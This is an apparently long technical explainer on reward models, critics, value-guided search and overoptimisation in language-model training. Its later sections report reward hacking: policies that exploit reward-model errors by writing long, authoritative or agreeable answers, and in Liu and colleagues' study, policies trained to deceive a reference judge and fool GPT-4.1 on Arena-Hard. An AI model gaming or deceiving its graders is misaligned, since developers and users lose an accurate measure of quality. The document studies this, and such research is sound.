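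The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model's ability to tell a good essay from gibberish is little help in training a policy that never writes gibberish. In a further experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the most effective reward model differed from one language model to another. One reward model gave every policy's outputs the widest spread of scores, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

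## What does a value function add to a reward?

A reward model scores finished outputs, while a value function estimates the expected reward from a partial output, so it can help guide the model during generation. The value function depends only on the reward and the policy, so it contains no new information about what is good. In the formulas below, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value under policy $\pi$ of the state $s$, which consists of the prompt and the text so far.

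The better way to open an essay can depend on how a program will finish it. Suppose that essays with opening A end up scoring 9 or 1 with equal chance, and essays with opening B always score 6. The value of A is 5 and the value of B is 6, so a program that writes only one ending should choose B. But if the program writes two endings and keeps the better one, the chance that at least one of A's endings scores 9 is three in four. Opening A then scores $0.75\times 9+0.25\times 1=7$ on average, while B still scores 6.

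Values are harder to learn than rewards because they depend on the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts a reward model, which usually stays fixed while the policy trains, with a critic, the usual name for a trained value function. Developers have to update the critic after each batch of outputs because the policy has changed.

### AlphaGo

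AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the classic example of an imitator improved by value estimates. Its developers first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. They improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then used the results of such games to train a value network, which estimated the chance of winning from any position. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, count its use of a value network to guide search among the historic successes of reinforcement learning. The program chose each move roughly as follows:

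1. The policy network picked out a few plausible moves from the hundreds that the rules allowed.
2. The program explored these moves and the likely replies to them, several turns deep.
3. At each new position, the value network estimated the chance of winning. The program averaged this with the result of one quick simulated game.
4. The program passed the estimate back to the moves that led there and spent more of its search on the promising ones.
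5. When time ran out, it played the move it had explored most.

The imitating network narrowed the search, and the value network made it unnecessary to explore every line to the end of the game. Go suits this method well because a computer can play millions of practice games and the rules determine who won each one, whereas there are no such rules for judging an essay.

### Which words earned the score?

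Value functions also help during training. A language model may write thousands of tokens and receive one score at the end. Working out which tokens deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment. With a value function, the credit for adding token $a$ to the text $s$ is its advantage, the amount by which it changes the expected reward:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=V^{\pi}(s\cdot a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

If the model chooses openings A and B equally often, the value before it starts is 5.5. Choosing A lowers the value to 5, an advantage of −0.5. If a good ending then raises the value to 9, the ending has an advantage of +4. The two advantages add up to 3.5, the difference between the final score and the initial value, and all of that gain comes from the ending.

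Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RLHF, estimates these advantages with a critic. Let $\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ be the change in the critic's estimate at token $t$, with the actual reward taking the place of the estimate once the text is complete. PPO gives token $t$ the credit

$$\hat A_t^{\mathrm{PPO}}=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

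where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language model training usually leaves this out.) With $\lambda=0$, the credit is just the change at that token, which relies entirely on the critic. With $\lambda=1$, the changes add up to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline, the number subtracted from the reward. In the successful essay, opening A gets −0.5 with $\lambda=0$ and +3.5 with $\lambda=1$.

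Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and every token of output $i$ gets the same credit:

$$\hat A_{i,t}^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If four essays score 9, 1, 6 and 6, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.87, so the credits are 1.22, −1.57, 0.17 and 0.17. The first two essays both started with opening A. One raises the probability of that opening and the other lowers it.

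The direction of GRPO's credit is still correct on average. If the group mean is 5.5, opening A gets +3.5 half the time and −4.5 the other half before the division, which averages to −0.5, the same as with an exact value function. But each credit is 4 points away from that average, so it would take about 250 essays with opening A to reduce the typical error of the average to 0.25, half the size of the effect. An exact value function with $\lambda=0$ gives −0.5 every time.

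### Why developers dropped the critic

Developers usually train a critic by minimising the squared difference between its estimate at each token and the reward that the output eventually received. Squared error pulls predictions towards the average, which is what a value should be, although the same effect blurs pictures. *TPPO* (2026) explains that for tasks with right and wrong answers, the average is the share of the policy's completions that succeed.

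The critic is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a number, so developers have to run and train a second large network. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes 80% more computation than GRPO when the two networks are the same size.

The estimates also have to be good enough to justify the cost. With $\lambda=1$, a bad critic doesn't push training in the wrong direction on average, because

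$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[V(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=V(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

Subtracting a number from the reward doesn't change the average update, as long as the number doesn't depend on the next token. But a poorly chosen number makes the updates noisier. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is a decent choice and doesn't require a second network.

Venkatraman and colleagues, who trained a model with 4 billion parameters in most of their experiments, found that an ordinary critic did better than the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, and worse on Sudoku. To estimate the value of a half-filled Sudoku grid, a critic has to determine whether the numbers so far fit a complete solution, which requires solving much of the puzzle.

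They then gave the critic information the policy didn't have. For Sudoku and the reasoning puzzles, this was the correct answer. For the programs, it was the policy's other attempts at the same problem and their scores. The better-informed critics led to the highest rewards on every task. As the equation above shows, the critic's estimate is only subtracted from the reward, so the extra information doesn't distort training as long as it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose.

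Venkatraman and colleagues also suggest that earlier tests underestimated critics. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, which did much to popularise training without a critic, compared PPO only at $\lambda=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.95$, the change in value 200 tokens later has a weight of about 0.00004, so nearly all the credit in a long answer depends on the critic's estimates. On the reasoning puzzles, a $\lambda$ of about 0.9999 led to clearly higher rewards than a $\lambda$ of 1, a difference that testing only 0.95 and 1 would miss.

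### Critics that reason first

Shan and colleagues suggest that the estimates are poor because an ordinary critic scores an unfinished answer in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Judging a half-finished proof may require working out where it leads, which can take many more steps. They cite a proof that some value functions are too complex for any network of fixed depth, given a widely believed assumption in complexity theory. If the fixed number of steps is the obstacle, a larger critic won't help much, but one that writes out its reasoning might.

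To test this, they kept one policy fixed, the base model Qwen3-8B, and trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its success on mathematics problems. They stopped the policy's answers partway through, had it complete each one 16 times, and used the average result as the true value. At each size, they trained ten critics from different random starts. The ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their results varied sharply between the ten runs. Critics that reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 10 had smaller errors at every size, improved steadily with size, and varied much less between runs.

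The prompt for these critics also included the policy's size and recent average success rate, because the value of a half-finished answer depends on which model will finish it. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the policy, but its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.164 without this information and 0.129 with it. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained on the policy's actual results, had an error of 0.051. Being good at mathematics is evidently not enough to predict where a particular weaker model will fail.

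Shan and colleagues then used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic to train the policy, a method they call Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC). They compared it with GRPO and with VC-PPO, a version of PPO whose ordinary critic gets extra training in advance. The scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Critic | Main run | Mean of three runs | Total computation (GRPO = 1) |
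|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 50.22 | 49.96 | 1 |
| VC-PPO | ordinary | 50.39 | 50.85 | 2.1 |
| GenAC | reasons first | 51.90 | not reported | 4.5 |

GenAC leads GRPO by 1.7 points in the main run, and most of that lead comes from two of the six sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2025. The best run of VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary critic, scored 51.23, only 0.7 points below a single GenAC run. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, which favours GenAC because it uses more computation per step, although the researchers report that the others had levelled off by the end while GenAC was still improving. They did not try to reduce the computation GenAC needs. Its critic scored a new passage about every 120 tokens, and scoring longer passages would save much of that computation.

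The evidence that reasoning makes critics more accurate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes better policies.

### Choosing at every step

A value function can also improve outputs without changing the policy. Best-of-N compares finished outputs, while value-guided search uses the value function to compare candidates for the next step and continues from the best one.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and the better of two complete attempts succeeds 20% of the time. If a perfect value function chooses between two candidates at every step, a step goes wrong only when both candidates are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The task then succeeds 66% of the time. Best-of-N would need about ten complete attempts to match that.

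*KARL* (2026), a March report from the software company Databricks, applied this to a search agent, a language model that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer has to satisfy several conditions and the evidence is spread over about 100,000 documents. The developers had the trained agent answer practice questions, then trained a separate model with 4 billion parameters to predict, at each token, whether the attempt would end in a correct answer. The search works as follows:

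1. The agent writes two candidates for its next step, such as two different search queries.
2. The value model estimates the chance of success after each.
3. The program keeps the candidate with the higher estimate and carries it out.
4. The program repeats these steps until the agent gives an answer.
5. It runs the whole search several times and takes a vote among the answers, giving more weight to answers with higher estimates.

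With 17 searches, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.4%. The weighted vote worked better than either a simple majority vote or taking the single answer with the highest estimate.

Much of this gain may come from making many attempts. Another version of the agent, trained on two kinds of task, scored 58.5% with one attempt. When it made 20 attempts in parallel, read all the answers and wrote a final one, it scored 69.5% without a value model. The difference between 70.4% and 69.5% is about two of the 230 test questions. Because the guided agent writes two candidates at every step, its 17 searches involve roughly as much writing as 34 ordinary attempts.

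*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) tested a version without a trained critic. Agents carried out 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer. At each turn, the agent proposed four or eight actions, a second language model chose the one most likely to make progress, and the agent carried out only that one. This method is useful for agents on a person's own machine, where running eight complete attempts and keeping the best is rarely possible.

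| Agent | One action per turn | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The agents also needed 40–50% fewer turns, partly because the second model rarely chose to repeat a command that had already failed. But the two models together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The models that chose the commands were also better at these tasks than the agents, with success rates above 80%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model steering a weaker one, and the researchers did not test using a weaker model to choose.

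Bhandari and colleagues prove that the guided agent does at least as well as the original one if its chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero under the original policy. The average covers the situations that the guided agent reaches. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the agent makes the best use of the extra computation.

A value model trained on ordinary essays gives opening A a 5 and opening B a 6, so the program picks B whenever both are available. But if the program can later choose between two endings, opening A leads to an average score of 7. Value-guided search with two candidates at each step gets a mean score of 6.25, compared with 5.5 for a single essay and 7 for writing two complete essays and keeping the better one. Choosing at every step helps when a task has many places to go wrong, but it helps much less when the best results come from openings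 that look risky.

### Grading the steps themselves

Like a value function, a process reward model scores unfinished work, and people often confuse the two. A process reward model grades each step of an answer, such as a line of algebra. In early versions, people labelled the steps by hand. A step can be correct and still have a low value, because a valid line of algebra may not help solve the problem. The value can also stay high after a mistake if the policy usually corrects it.

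The distinction has become less clear because hand labels are expensive. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the common alternative, in which a program has a model complete each partial answer several times and uses the share of correct results as the label. That share estimates the partial answer's value for the model that wrote the completions. However, a grader trained on these labels usually stays fixed, while a critic keeps changing with the policy.

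The more important difference is in how training uses the scores. Using a critic as a baseline doesn't change the objective the policy is trained to maximize, but adding step grades to the reward does, so any errors in the grades become part of the objective.

*FunPRM* used step grades to choose among eight programs that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for each of 131 problems. Code has no obvious steps, so the researchers asked for programs divided into functions, graded each function and averaged the grades. This solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 77.1% for o4-mini alone and 79.4% for a reward model that graded only whole programs. An existing process reward model solved 78.1%, less than the whole-program grader. Grading steps seems to help only when the steps are meaningful units, and even then it solved only two more problems here than grading whole programs.

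### Does training need a value function?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for value functions in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, he said, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. With a value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps of reasoning could immediately become less likely to try it again.

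Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a built-in value function, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because they can already sense how well they are doing. This analogy doesn't show that a critic for language models would work as well.

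Patel raised the objection from DeepSeek's R1 report that predicting the result from a partial line of reasoning may be too hard, because there are so many possible lines and a model can pursue a wrong idea and then correct itself. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". The results for ordinary critics suggest that the prediction is hard, as DeepSeek argued, but reasoning critics' results support Sutskever's view that training can overcome the difficulty. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) likewise attributes the critics' failures to a mismatch between their design and the way the policy uses earlier text.

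The case against critics is mostly practical. GRPO and methods derived from it dominate reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and they have produced strong reasoning models without a value function. Sutskever conceded that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. Likewise, in the example of opening A, GRPO's credits averaged out to the right answer after enough essays. If running more attempts takes less compute than training a good critic, developers have little reason to train one. Critics become more worthwhile as tasks get longer, because each attempt takes more compute and still produces only one score.

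In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut that Sutskever described. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write proofs for mathematical olympiad problems, with up to 50,000 tokens per attempt. Their method takes part of an earlier attempt and has the policy continue it 16 times, for 10,000 tokens each. The critic estimates the value at the end of each continuation, and each continuation's credit is its value minus the group's average. This is close to GRPO, except that the method scores most of these continuations without finishing the proof.

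The method depends on the critic's accuracy, so the program compares the critic's estimates for each problem with the grades of finished proofs and uses them for training only once they are close enough. When the researchers dropped this per-problem check, scores began to fall. Continuations of 2,000 tokens reached a peak score of 16.6% and worked less well than longer ones, probably because the critic's estimates were more accurate for longer passages.

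With the full method, the model passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and it eventually reached 20.6%. The higher final score is weak evidence against Sutskever's concession. Both methods went through the same limited set of problems repeatedly, and GRPO's score peaked at 18.5%, so more training on those problems would probably not have raised GRPO's score to 20.6%. However, the test has only 60 problems, and two points is a small difference. The check on the critic also requires several attempts at each problem during training, so Wen and colleagues don't yet have a version for developers who use each problem only once.

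## What happens when the measure of quality is wrong?

Reward models, critics and step graders only estimate what people want. When a developer selects or trains on their scores, the process favours both good outputs and outputs whose scores are too high. Enough selection or training leads to overoptimisation, in which the overrated outputs predominate and the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

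Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have a flaw that the reward model misses, such as impressive but invented facts in an essay. People would score these outputs 1, but the reward model scores them 10. The other 99% follow the three-answer example, and the reward model scores them correctly. Given two random outputs, the reward model ranks the worse one higher only when exactly one is flawed. This happens about 2% of the time, so the reward model is about 98% accurate by the usual measure.

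Best-of-N then gives these results:

| $N$ | Chance of a flawed output | Reward model's mean score | True mean score | Win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.56 | 4.47 | 50% |
| 8 | 8% | 7.49 | 6.79 | 74% |
| 16 | 15% | 8.52 | 7.18 | 76% |
| 64 | 47% | 9.47 | 5.20 | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 9.92 | 1.61 | 8% |

True quality peaks at 7.18 with 17 draws and then falls, while the reward model's scores keep rising. With 84 or more draws, the user would do better to take a single output without selection. Flawed outputs are rare, but the program returns one whenever it draws one, which happens 92% of the time with 256 draws.

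Training against the same reward model has a similar effect. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a true mean that rises from 6.48 at $\beta=2$ to 7.09 at $\beta=1$, then falls to 5.58 at $\beta=0.5$ and 2.23 at $\beta=0.25$ as flawed outputs replace excellent ones.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that a single score stands for many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, so outputs of very different merit can get the same score. Training then favours whichever of these outputs is easiest to produce. Chatbots often end up giving long answers, sounding authoritative or agreeing with the user. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits errors in its reward like this.

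### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality during training would require people to rate outputs at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against those models using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

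For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described how the gold score changed:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)}$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting model $q$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far from $q$, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

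A developer can't decide when to stop from the KL divergence alone, because the divergence at which quality peaks depends on the method. Reinforcement learning took more divergence than best-of-N to improve the outputs, and also more to make them worse. Larger policies started better and gained less from training, but they overoptimised by about the same amount and peaked at about the same divergence.

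DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the balance between divergence and quality but didn't stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

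### Is best-of-N a poor method?

Theorists disagree about how much of the failure is best-of-N's fault. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the starting model's outputs, and measure success by the mean true reward. If $\Delta$ is the size of the reward model's error on an output, its average over the outputs of a new policy $\pi$ satisfies

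$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{\pi}{q}\,\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{2}\right]\varepsilon^2}\le\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The last step holds for best-of-N because it makes no output more than $N$ times as likely. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.9 because 1% of outputs have an error of 9.

Drawing more outputs reduces the risk of missing a good one but lets this error grow. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of $N$, the loss from best-of-N can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the loss from the best possible method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

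Their alternative is more cautious about very high scores. It multiplies each output's starting probability by

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ in ordinary reward training rises exponentially. In the example, a $\beta$ of about 0.45 puts $\lambda$ at 5. The flawed outputs, with a score of 10, then get a multiplier only a quarter larger than the excellent ones, with a score of 9. The method returns an excellent answer 89% of the time and a flawed one 11% of the time, for a true mean of 8.10.

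Extra draws only bring the program closer to that distribution, so they can't lower quality without limit. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the cautious method's accuracy didn't fall. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ well, because at 0.01 or below, the method in the example would return only flawed outputs.

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N a year later. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges a pair of typical outputs, and measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected output wins. They prove that, under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is as good as any method that draws outputs and scores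 them, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The results are compatible because the assumptions differ. The earlier paper's hardest cases depend on rare outputs with very high true rewards. Missing those outputs greatly lowers the mean reward but hardly changes the win rate.

Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is usually the more meaningful measure, because developers see comparisons but never a true score. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change the squared error without changing which output best-of-N selects. They note that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the cautious method, in quality or in the number of draws. But a win rate counts every loss equally, whether the losing answer is slightly dull or dangerous. When some failures are far worse than others, mean reward is the better measure, as long as someone can say how bad each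 failure is.

Neither paper defends a very large $N$. In the example, the win rate falls to 8% at 256 draws. As a simple fix, Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ outputs and returning a random one from the top $N/M$. With $M=8$ and many draws, the program picks from the top eighth of the model's outputs. In the example, that eighth contains all the flawed and excellent outputs and a few ordinary ones, and its true mean is 7.85. With $M=100$, however, the top hundredth contains only flawed outputs. Both remedies make extra draws safe, but the developer still has to know roughly how often the reward model is wrong.

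### More accurate judges can train worse writers

Stories are a good test of these ideas because no program can check whether one is good. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story writers with judges of many sizes, using Qwen3 models throughout:

1. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.
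2. The reference judge labelled about 21,800 further pairs, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from these labels.
3. Some of the smaller judges learned by ordinary fine-tuning to answer only "A" or "B". Others wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and learned by reinforcement learning.
4. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on the result. The policy then wrote new stories for the next round.
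5. Every ten steps, the researchers had the small judge and the reference judge compare stories from different stages of training, and turned the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by an answer-only judge reached a higher peak in the reference judge's ratings. The exception was the setting with the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. The average lead over all eight settings was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the eight settings, but these intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

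The runs in which judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters show overoptimisation. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 points on the reference judge's scale at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the judge training it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. The two judges' scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. A fall of about 300 points means the reference judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time. The policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 on the reference judge's scale.

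The researchers also tried 4-billion-parameter judges without any training on story preferences. Policies trained with these judges peaked at a rating of 542 when the judge used reasoning and 476 when it did not. At step 460, the untrained reasoning judge's policy was slightly ahead of the trained reasoning judge's, 542 to 501, but ten steps earlier it was behind, 414 to 577. Single ratings are therefore too noisy to support much.

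Larger policies declined sooner under a reasoning judge of this size. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but the ratings alone aren't enough to establish that.

Raychev and colleagues are cautious about attributing the difference between the judges to reasoning, because the reasoning judges were also trained by a different method. The reference judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies' peaks, it preferred the answer-only side's story in 42, close to an even split. No people rated the stories. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line, which suggests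 that the reference judge missed a fault most readers would notice.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general instructions and at first sight found the opposite. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Policies trained with answer-only judges overoptimised as usual, but those trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the reference judge, even on new prompts.

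When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the successful policies had learned to deceive the reference judge instead of writing better answers, even though the judge's instructions included a rule against such tricks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public test called Arena-Hard. A policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on that test.

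The results may conflict because the judges were trained differently. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to copy the reference judge's reasoning, and the judges were much less effective without that step. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gave no reasoning to copy. A small judge that closely imitates the reference judge may also reproduce its weaknesses, which the policy can then exploit. If so, a rising gold score doesn't prove that quality is rising, and the ratings in both studies measure success with a particular judge.

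### Flaws that image rewards miss

With pictures, a person can often see the damage at a glance. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on each of three rewards separately. The first, HPS, predicts which pictures people will prefer. The second uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present, and the third uses a multimodal model to check whether the picture matches the prompt.

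Training on HPS produced garish colours, while training on the object detector produced plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Under all three rewards, and under HPS and the detector combined, the pictures had structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, with errors in only one picture of each pair, and tested eight existing reward models. The most accurate, ImageReward, scored the error-free picture higher 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 53% for HPS and 42% for a widely used aesthetic score, which is worse than guessing. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Combining rewards helped only partly, because they shared this weakness.

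Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for the missing quality. They asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic errors, used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the wording of the question automatically, and took the probability of "no" as the reward. GPT-4o then graded pictures from the version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
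|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and the error reward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. The error reward raised realism above its original level but removed most of the gain in attractiveness. In the 1-billion-parameter version, HPS alone raised all three grades, so a reward with this weakness can still do more good than harm when the starting model is poor.

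### Penalties for purple prose

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) also had to add penalties as problems appeared in training *POLARIS*, a small story-writing model. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on about 1,400 prompts, each paired with a published human story. Gemini 3 Flash graded every story, adding points for qualities such as character and voice and subtracting them for faults such as clichés. Models rewarded for the positive qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers penalized overwrought language. Short stories also earned inflated grades because they gave the judge fewer sentences to find fault with, so the researchers reduced the reward for stories shorter than requested.

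In a blind test, two human raters scored 60 pieces of writing by three models, and POLARIS beat the model it was trained from in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The raters still found much of the prose heavy and noticed contradictory details. They rated POLARIS about equal to a Qwen model three times as large, which it beat 51% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used in training, rated POLARIS 134 Elo points above the same Qwen model, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The two tests used different prompts and there were only two human raters, but the gap is what we would expect if POLARIS had learned to suit the judge's preferences slightly better than people's.

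Such a penalty works only for faults that someone has already noticed. It also becomes part of the reward and adds its own errors to it.

### Limits on drift

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, where the reward model is most reliable, so nobody has to identify the fault. In the opening example, $\beta=1$ works much better than $\beta=0.25$. With language models, however, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the learned reward model's score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so in their experiments it was no better than stopping earlier. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty and left it out.

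In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, a weaker limit worked better. As they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, the best rating from the reference judge rose from under 400 to 1,122. These runs lasted only about 260 steps and used an answer-only judge. A strong limit mostly prevents improvement if training ends before overoptimisation begins.

Image generators show the trade-off more clearly, and He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to avoid it by applying the KL penalty only to suspicious pictures. At each training step, their method ranks the new pictures by the training reward and by two other reward models. It then penalises the roughly 10% whose rank under the training reward is furthest above their rank under the other two models. Whenever the policy has moved far enough from the reference model, the method resets the reference model to the current policy so that the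 penalty doesn't hold back later progress. It also gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, one for writing requested words legibly and one for placing requested objects correctly. They checked overall quality with HPSv3, a preference model that played no part in the training:

| KL penalty | Legible words | HPSv3 | Correct objects | HPSv3 |
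|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| None | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| On every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| On suspicious pictures (GARDO) | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

With GARDO, the model learned the tasks almost as well as it did without a penalty, and it avoided most of the damage. But in the object task, its HPSv3 score was lower than before training and well below its score with a penalty on every picture.

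GARDO also depends on the two other reward models, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, to detect bad pictures. In Hong and colleagues' test of structural errors, these were right 68% and 42% of the time. GARDO may therefore miss the same errors that most image rewards miss.

He and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also causes overoptimisation, because it can turn a meaningless difference into a strong signal. If four pictures score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last one gets a credit of 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the word task without a KL penalty, leaving out the division raised the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32, still far below the original 9.70.

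### Larger judges and earlier stopping

Larger judges helped more reliably in the story experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. (These ratings come from a larger comparison than the earlier ones, so the scales differ.) Across the settings, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

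Judging can take a lot of compute, since the judge has to read every output. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy. A larger judge can also only come closer to the labels it learned from. If the reference judge, or the voters behind it, rewards the wrong thing, a closer copy will reward it too.

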